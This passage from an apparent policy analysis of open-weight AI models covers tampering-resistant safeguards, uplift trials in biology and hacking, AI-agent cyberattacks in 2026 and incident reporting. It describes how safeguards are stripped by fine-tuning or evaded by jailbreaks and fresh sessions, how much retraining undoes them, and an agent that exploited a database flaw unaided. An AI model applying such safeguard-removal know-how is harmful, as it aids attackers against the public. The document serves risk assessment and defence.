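Other limits work in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledged that they might not have brought out the model's full capability. Their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, their tools were simple, and they did not try to teach the model the dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some had margins of error of several points. The first comparison also depends on whether OpenAI had classified o3 correctly. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so its best models were already close to the High threshold.

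A worst-case estimate also goes out of date. It describes what a skilled team could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but attackers can apply any later improvement in training methods, data or tools to the same weights.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with a moving target, used internal standards and had no outside oversight. The moving target matters because small additions build up, a problem the study also raises. SecureBio took part in the testing and outside experts commented on it, but OpenAI chose the standard and made the decision. OpenAI still did more than competitors such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which, Özcan and colleagues note, published models of similar capability within weeks without comparable evaluations.

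This lack of testing is the norm. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It set out four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family met the criteria for all four, and most met none. The other 36 aren't necessarily dangerous, since many may be too weak to do serious harm. But developers' reports usually describe practices designed for closed models, so a government that wants altered versions tested would have to commission the tests itself. For a foreign model, it may get the weights only when everyone else does.

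### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model's weights. Researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out in the first place.

The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed material about biological threats from the training data. O'Brien and Casper, who worked on that study, report in a later paper with colleagues that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtering significantly reduced what the model knew about the subject but also removed many harmless documents.

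OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company roughly halved several kinds of biological training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving is a weak measure, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering works best when it covers an entire field of science, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot AI's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro give some reason for doubt, since removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on the company's hacking test by less than ten points.

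Filtering also leaves the model able to learn the removed material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much extra training was needed to restore the removed knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Their own method also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then trained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. The results for a model with about a billion weights were as follows.

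| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with repeated suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million |

The new method made the safeguard about twenty times harder to undo than filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest. General ability hardly changed, though performance in biology, the most closely related subject, fell somewhat more than it did with filtering. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after about eight times as much retraining as the table shows. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text originally used to train the model, and anyone able to fine-tune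 a model could retrain it on that much.

A newer approach puts sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network does so only some of the time. The developer can then delete the module, so one training run can produce several versions of a model. A developer might publish the version without virology and let approved laboratories use the full one through the developer's own servers.

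Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training were clearly less robust. However, the simulated attacker was weak, with only about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject. The researchers say a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover part of the knowledge, even from a model trained on filtered data.

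Researchers use different attacks and measures, as *TamperBench* (2026) points out, so it is hard to say which safeguard is the most durable. The results also may not hold for much larger models. The largest model in the modular study had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Encouragingly, in both experiments the knowledge gap between protected and ordinary models, or the effort needed to close it, grew with model size. But a very large model may be able to work out dangerous facts from harmless text, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem. And no filter on the training data prevents a user from giving the model the missing documents or letting it search for them.

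Because people can share altered copies, these safeguards also have to hold against the most capable attacker. If it costs $50,000 to restore a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, few criminals would pay that, but one who did could share the restored model with others. A developer that relies on such a safeguard should state what it costs to undo, and officials should ask who might pay that much.

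### Trials with people: biology

Tests on altered models show what the models can do, but not whether they make a person more dangerous. Researchers study that by measuring uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using a model. In a randomized trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

The largest such trial in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The organisers ran it because nobody knew whether a novice could use a model like OpenAI's o3 to do hands-on laboratory work, according to an account by one of them published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The model had done better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

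*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial more closely resembles the use of an altered open-weight model.

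The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

This trial therefore doesn't prove that models are unhelpful. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. To detect a doubling from 6.6% by the usual statistical standards, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

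Other measures from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On one of the three central tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the group without models. The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they had not planned the analysis before the trial, but it uses much more of the data.

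### Why written tasks give a different answer

Novices gain far more from models on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group had only the internet. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight. On a test of practical virology, they scored 27.7%, while the control group scored 5.1% and experts without AI scored 22.2%.

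Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, which is between three and four times as high. They describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The evidence is also weaker than the interval suggests, because only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the programming tasks, were randomly assigned to have a model or not. The other ten, from fields such as philosophy and English, did the written tasks and alternated between having a model and not having one.

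The same kind of help can matter a lot on paper but little in the laboratory, partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos that also had an internet-only control group, starts from the premise that an untrained person's main obstacle in biology is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge.

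Novices also find it hard to judge a model's answers. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a beginner is unlikely to notice. An expert would have caught some of them and asked better questions. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since two in five never gave a model a photograph of their work. In the written study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some people must have ignored good answers or made them worse.

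Finally, a single mistake, such as contaminating a dish, can ruin weeks of laboratory work. On a set of questions, by contrast, someone who answers 17% correctly still gets credit for those answers.

The exception in the written study was a long virology problem, on which the group with models scored 53% and the control group 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the right source quickly, which would help a beginner much more than someone who already knows the literature. The task also had flaws, including instructions that the researchers had accidentally left out.

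Governments can better estimate how many people could plan an attack from the written results, and how many could carry one out from the laboratory results. Neither trial tested the laboratory work of trained biologists, who start closer to success and can check a model's answers.

### Trials with people: hacking

The first large trial of AI-assisted hacking found little benefit from access to AI, even though hacking requires no lab work and a model can do the hacking itself. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading AI models and the other half none. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attacks on practice systems between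 September 2025 and January 2026.

Most differences in completion rates between participants with and without AI were too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices the basic skills, or the motivation, to keep going.

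The models' safeguards may have lowered these figures. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants had to ask again at least three times. An altered open-weight model would not have slowed them down in this way.

A few months later, the trial's results no longer reflected what novices could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to an AI agent, a program that lets a model run commands and act on the results. Using two Anthropic models available in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and its supervisor needed no knowledge of hacking. People in the earlier trial had up to eight hours and used AI as a chatbot that gave advice.

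One of the two models was Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model published in June 2026, roughly matched it on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. RAND didn't try GLM-5.2 on its challenges, but by that summer, about five months after the last participant had finished, anyone could probably download a model able to solve many of them. As with "The Last Ones", the practice systems had no defenders to respond to an attack.

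The newest trial used an open-weight model from the start. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people in China to test the security of a simulated company network for eight hours. They paired participants with similar experience in security testing, then randomly gave one person in each pair access to an agent running DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model.

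Participants with the model scored 65.95 points on average for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest individual score came from someone working without a model. Thirteen of the 20 participants with the model got into the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. That is a difference of 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 70 if one ignores the pairing. Not all participants were beginners, so the result is better evidence about moderately skilled attackers than about novices.

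The researchers also let the agent work alone. It scored 76 points, more than the average person scored with or without its help, but never got into the internal network. Testing the model alone would not have shown what it could do with a person. In the written biology study, by contrast, people often made the model's results worse. Neither kind of test can therefore replace the other.

Participants with the model were also more likely to go outside the systems they had permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Criminals would not have permission in the first place, but the finding suggests that attacks with AI agents could damage systems that the attacker did not intend to affect.

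### Why trials go out of date

Trials with people are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. According to UK AISI, AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months, which would mean about two doublings between the trial's end and December 2026. People's skill in using the models also changes.

Old trials are a little more useful than this suggests, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A trial with the best closed models of mid-2025 gave an early indication of what people might do with the open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026. But by December 2026, the best open-weight models had passed that level, at least in hacking. A 2025 trial that found little uplift is therefore weak evidence about a release in 2027, while one that found a large uplift remains relevant because attackers can still use the older models.

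Researchers can keep a trial current by saving its tasks and repeating them with each new model. RAND's second study shows that this can take little work when an agent can do the whole task. In biology, people still have to do the laboratory work, so a government could repeat only the most informative parts, such as the steps where most novices failed.

### Filling in the formula

Trials can help estimate two terms in the formula for added risk, the probabilities of a harm with and without the release. The earlier example of an invented crime illustrates how much trials can contribute to these estimates. With web search alone, 20% of those who tried made a workable plan, and one attempt in 100 succeeded.

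Suppose either that the ratio from the laboratory trial, 0.79, applies to carrying out the plan, or that the odds ratio from the written study, 4.16, applies to making the plan. The other steps stay the same.

| Evidence used | Successes per 100 attempts | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 1.0 | |
| Laboratory trial, applied to carrying out the plan | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
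| Written study, applied to making the plan | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.2 |

According to the laboratory trial, models might have reduced the number of successes by three-quarters or increased it by more than 150%. The written study gives a much narrower range, but only because it assumes that when people's odds of answering test questions correctly improve, their odds of making a workable plan improve by the same factor, and this assumption affects the result more than the data do.

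Every trial described here also compared people who had a model with people who had none, which is the wrong baseline for judging a single release. In the earlier example, a new model added only 0.1 successes per 100 attempts to what existing open models made possible. The range from the laboratory trial is 24 times as wide as that increase. Giving the control group the best existing open-weight model would provide the right baseline, but the difference between the groups would be smaller, so the trial would need many more people. Such a trial is feasible only for a step where the new model appears much better, such as the one where the older model's users usually got stuck.

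We can learn little from trials about how many people would attempt an attack. RAND found that AI helped novices most at the start, and later that an attack cost a few dollars. Both findings suggest that more people might attempt one, but trials with paid volunteers can't show how many criminals would. Trials also don't measure the size of the harm. The laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how many people would get the materials.

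Researchers fill such gaps with expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes nine models that break cyberattacks into steps. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. This approach covers every term in the formula and makes the assumptions visible, so others can dispute them one at a time.

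Such estimates can be far off, though. Before the laboratory trial, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the central tasks without models and 27% with them. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the predictions were too high by factors of about two and five. A risk estimate that relies on the same kind of judgement at several steps could be wrong by more, so officials should see its whole range before they compare it with a limit. For an outcome as grave as an epidemic, they should give more weight to the upper end of that range than to its middle.

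## Evidence after release: harms, benefits and mixed effects

Once a model is public, governments can observe some of what trials leave out, such as how many criminals use it and how much damage they do. But investigators often know what happened to the victim but not which model the offender used, and they never see what the offender would have done without it.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest documented harm comes from small open image models, which people use to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that works to find and remove images of child sexual abuse. Its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) states that in 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to be realistic depictions of such abuse, and put 65% of the videos in the most extreme category. *AI-Generated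 Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, so the yearly rate nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The true amount is certainly larger, since the IWF describes its findings as only "a partial view" (Euronews, 2026). The growth is less certain, because the count would rise if analysts searched harder or the public reported more, even if offenders made no more images than before.

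The counts also don't show how many of the images came from open models. Some offenders use ready-made apps, which require no technical skill and often need only one photograph of a child. These apps may run open or closed models, and an analyst usually can't tell which from the finished image.

The timing of the change is better evidence. Developers released several open video models in 2025, and offenders began using them immediately, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Before then, most convincing videos were deepfakes and face-swaps. Within a year, offenders were using written prompts and still images to make films with several characters and scenes, some with children's voices.

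Offenders also have fewer alternatives to open models here than in most crimes. They can fine-tune an open model on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in those photographs again, and no lawful hosting company would knowingly do this for them. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image models add considerably to the risk. Each further image model may add less, because an offender who already has a good one gains little from a slightly better one. The first open video models, however, made a new kind of abuse material possible. Officials concerned about this harm should therefore watch for new kinds of output more than for higher benchmark scores.

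The models causing this harm fall below the size thresholds in many rules, so the harm could keep growing even if every developer complied with those rules.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The evidence on hacking changed within about two months. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

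The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which security specialists designed to test defences. These programs let an AI model run hacking tools, react to the results and continue with little supervision. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), NCSC officials attributed the speed and low cost of the attacks to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission, for example through stolen accounts.

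Johnson also reports a case described by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a very common type of flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a database.

None of the weaknesses in the British cases was new, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the frameworks work faster than people, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. The main effect so far may therefore be more attempted attacks.

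Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which published preliminary statistics for the first time in October. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give these totals for unauthorised access:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
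|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

A fivefold rise from one month to the next is far too large to be chance, but the link with AI is less certain. *Double Trouble* reports a general belief that many of the breaches involved AI, but doesn't give a count. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. If 100 of them each file a report, that attack adds 100 to the total. In December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reported a surge in breaches through outside suppliers. But the figures also leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number of breaches is higher.

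On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI identified neither the American agencies attacked nor the culprits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) names one framework, ARTEX, and lists signs of its use, including rapid bursts of traffic and the word "artex" in the attacker's requests. These signs alone do not show which model was used, because an attacker can connect ARTEX to different models.

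### Why the attacks don't show what open release added

To estimate what open models added, an analyst would need to know how many attacks used one and how many of those attackers could have switched to resold access. The NCSC named open models and resold access together and gave no share for either.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 AI-assisted attacks succeed in one autumn, 600 of them with open-weight models and 400 with resold access.

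| Resold access | Of the 600, how many would have succeeded without open models | Added by open models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and plentiful | 500 | 100 |
| Scarce, because developers close accounts quickly | 150 | 450 |

The same 600 attacks could therefore mean that open models added 100 attacks or 450. Open models may also have contributed to the other 400, since resellers who compete with free models have to keep their prices low.

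A single release contributes even less. If 200 of the 600 attackers used the newest open-weight model, and 180 of them would have succeeded with an older one, that release added 20 attacks. Loui's account suggests such cases are common. He said many groups do well enough with older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. A ban on the open releases of summer 2026 would not have stopped these groups.

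If attackers were using older models, something else must help explain why attacks rose in the autumn, and the frameworks are one candidate. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and the FBI says attackers were using it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). But Moonshot AI also published the weights of Kimi K3 that summer, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and software companies were releasing record numbers of fixes, which attackers can study to find the underlying flaws. These changes came too close together for us to separate their effects by date.

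People resell access to closed models, so policymakers shouldn't assume perfect safeguards on those models when they set a baseline. Resold access still differs from access to an open model, because a developer that discovers a reseller can close the accounts.

### Measured benefits

There is less evidence of benefits, partly because nobody is required to report them. The Business Software Alliance, the trade group whose appeal to lawmakers Dille covered, credits open-weight models with lowering the cost of AI across industries. Its members have a stake in the matter, but independent tests also found savings of 60% and 98% in some comparisons on UK AISI's short hacking tasks.

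As with harm, the benefit depends on the alternative. A company saves a lot of money if an open model replaces an expensive closed one, but may save nothing if it replaces a cheap one, as CAISI's mixed results for DeepSeek V4-Pro showed.

Private hosting is most valuable to organisations that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere, because they may otherwise have to use a much weaker model or none. Their use is as hard to count as private misuse, since the developer has no record of either. By August 2025, developers had shared 160,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. That total is evidence of wide interest but a poor measure of benefit, because the number of people using each adaptation may range from none to a million, and some adaptations exist only to remove the safeguards.

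Open models also put pressure on the prices and terms of closed ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed in July that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers greater control. His agreement is some evidence for this, because Anthropic would gain from less competition. Economists could estimate the effect on prices by tracking what closed developers charge before and after a strong open release. They would need to compare price changes for tasks the open model does well with those for tasks it can't do, because AI prices change for other reasons too.

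Of the benefits of open release, safety research depends most directly on access to the weights. Researchers who can only send questions to a hosted model can't examine its internal calculations or retrain it as they choose. Access to open models let researchers discover that modest further training removes developers' safeguards. OpenAI also needed other companies' open models as a baseline when it assessed gpt-oss.

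Much of this safety research does not require the newest or largest models, however. The DETER experiments on removing dangerous knowledge used models with about a billion weights or fewer. Researchers can use models that are already public for many such studies and could use vetted access for some others, so the next release adds less to safety research than open models as a whole have. The exception is research on abilities that only the largest models have, such as working out dangerous facts from harmless text.

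### Finding flaws, for attack and for defence

Some effects are ambiguous because the same use of a model helps both attackers and defenders. In autumn 2026, AI was helping software makers find and repair flaws at unprecedented speed. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) takes these examples from a speech by Richard Horne, head of the NCSC.

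The use of ARTEX is also hard to classify as harmful or beneficial. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the software disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Some panels belonged to attackers and others to researchers and professional testers, so an observer who sees one running may not know which kind of use it is.

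Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends on how long flaws stay open to attack. Suppose attackers make one attempt a day on an exposed flaw and the system's owner takes 30 days to install the repair, so the flaw attracts 30 attempts. If AI then lets attackers make five attempts a day and lets the owner install the repair in 10 days, the flaw attracts 50 attempts. The owner is worse off despite working three times as fast. To face no more attempts than before, the owner would have to install the repair within six days.

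After a flaw is found, defenders have to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can skip all of this and don't care much if a tool fails. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Rushing repairs can also do harm. Johnson reports that widespread repairs of flaws found by AI appear to have been partly responsible for the November computer outages in the United States, which a tally of cyberattacks would not include.

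Other evidence favours defenders. The NCSC believes that established security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though future ones may generate less. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that makes such fires dangerous. In that case, attackers might gain at first and defenders later, once they have repaired or replaced old systems, but early victims, such as hospitals that lose their records, would still be harmed.

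### Whether wide access favours defenders

The signatories of July's open letter expected wide access to favour defenders, while Amodei thought it at least as likely to favour attackers. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both views. The surge in repairs confirms that capable models are very useful to defenders, but the best-documented success came without wide access. Selected organisations used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities while the public had no access to it. Restricted access can therefore give large software makers much of the benefit while leaving attackers with weaker tools.

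The letter's argument is stronger for defenders whom nobody would think to invite, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a security company in a poor country. An open-weight model may be the best tool they can get. A fair test would compare the number of flaws these defenders have repaired using open models with the number of attacks that used the same models, but nobody has published a count of the repairs.

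The attacks of autumn 2026 support Amodei's doubt about hacking in the short term, but they don't settle the question. Attackers exploited weaknesses that the systems' owners could already have repaired. Staff and money for repairs would have helped those owners more than better access to models.

### Biology

Amodei gave biology as his example of a field that could favour attackers, where the defence might take several years even in the best case. He cited the precedent of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The first members of the public received those vaccines about a year after the outbreak began, which was a record, but producing and distributing enough for everyone took much longer.

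A software company can send the same repair to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine maker has to test the vaccine and then manufacture and transport doses, and people have to agree to take them. In the numerical example, a software owner could break even by installing repairs within six days. No response that fast is possible against a new virus that has already spread, although governments can prepare by screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks.

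The laboratory trial with novices suggested that attackers in biology face obstacles that hackers don't. A biological attack is therefore less likely to succeed, but a successful one could do far more harm and be much harder to stop. The attacks of autumn 2026 do not show which of these differences matters more. A government that tolerated some open releases because hospitals and banks could repair their software would need a different reason to accept a comparable advance in biology.

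### What observation misses

The most serious harms may not have happened yet. Suppose nobody has carried out a biological attack with an open-weight model in the past two years. If the risk stayed constant, that record would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with an average of up to 1.5 attacks a year. It would also cover only the models available during those two years, which were less capable than today's.

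Harms also take time to observe. On 3 November, the NCSC acknowledged that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that AI was finding. Three weeks later, it dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Both statements may be true, since AI-assisted attacks can increase without a matching rise in all exploitation, but the public heard of the change roughly two months after it began. Two months without reported harm after an open release is therefore weak evidence of safety.

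Many cases never reach the statistics, since victims may not notice a theft or may prefer to hide it. Investigators can most easily recognise attackers who leave a framework's name in their requests, so they probably miss the more careful ones. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to link separate attacks to one group.

A simple tally of published misuse cases will also tend to overstate the share that involved closed models. The developer of a closed model can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has such records for a model that people run privately. Attackers who used an open model may be recorded as using an unknown AI, or no AI at all.

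### What incident reports would need to record

Better reports could solve some of these problems. A description of the damage is enough to help the victim, but estimating how much harm a release added takes more information.

| Information | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The model and version, and how investigators identified it | Separates confirmed cases from guesses |
| The route of access: downloaded weights, an ordinary account or resold access | Shows which measures could have stopped the offender |
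| Any removal of safeguards or further training | Shows whether the published model was enough |
| The framework and other tools, and the offender's apparent skill | Separates the model's contribution from theirs |
| The step the model helped with, and whether a repair was already available | Shows whether better defences would have prevented the harm |
| The dates of the attack and of its discovery | Lets analysts compare attacks with releases |
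| A shared number for reports that stem from one attack | Prevents a breach at one cloud provider from counting as a hundred |
| The damage, and any failed attempts | Helps to estimate the size of the harm and the chance of success |

Victims of a cyberattack can't supply all the evidence about how AI was used. Their records may show thousands of rapid requests without revealing which model produced them. Investigators can learn more if they obtain the attacker's server, where the software's settings may name the model. Developers of closed models and companies that rent out computing power hold other evidence. A public body would have to combine these accounts and protect victims' names, since companies will report less if they expect embarrassment.

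No report can record what the offender would have done without the new release, but investigators can test whether other models could have carried out the attack. They can rebuild the attacked system in isolation and run the same framework with an older open-weight model, then with a closed model that has safeguards. If the older model succeeds about as often, the new release probably added little to that attack. Repeating the test for many attacks would give a rough estimate of the share that depended on the new release. It would not show whether the offenders would have tried with a less convenient tool.

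This is too much work for every case, so a government should investigate a random sample. If investigators examined 100 of Japan's 830 October reports and found that 40 involved an open-weight model, the share among all 830 would probably lie between about 30% and 50%. Choosing the most dramatic cases instead could give a very different figure, and investigators couldn't tell how wrong it was.

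## Attempts to restrict models: what they reached and missed

A government could know exactly how much harm a model adds and still not know how much of it a restriction could prevent, because a restriction works only on people who obey it or can't get around it. The United States and China tried or proposed several restrictions in 2026. Nobody knows what attackers would otherwise have done, so these cases are not experiments, but each shows who was constrained and what alternatives remained.

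### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, only to the chips used to train them.

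The models became available again on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

The directive poorly matched the evidence behind it. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so nationality was a bad guide to danger. In practice the order affected every customer, including any who were using the models to repair software. Attackers could still use other closed models or GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that came out the same month. At most, then, the withdrawal could deny attackers the advantage of Anthropic's models over the next best tool for 19 days. No public count of attacks is precise enough to show a difference over so short a period.

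The additional safeguards were probably worth more than the 19 days of lost access, and no government could have obtained them from a developer that had already published its weights. If the jailbreak turned out to be trivial, users lost less than three weeks of access. That is one reason officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence against a hosted model than they would need for a permanent ban.

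### A review that leaves out open weights

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) also calls the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls like those of 12 June.

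The framework followed in August, and the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Hess and other reporters wrote that it exempts open-weight models from American companies, while MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese ones too. Without the text, outsiders can't confirm the exemption's scope or see what evidence, if any, officials had for it. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

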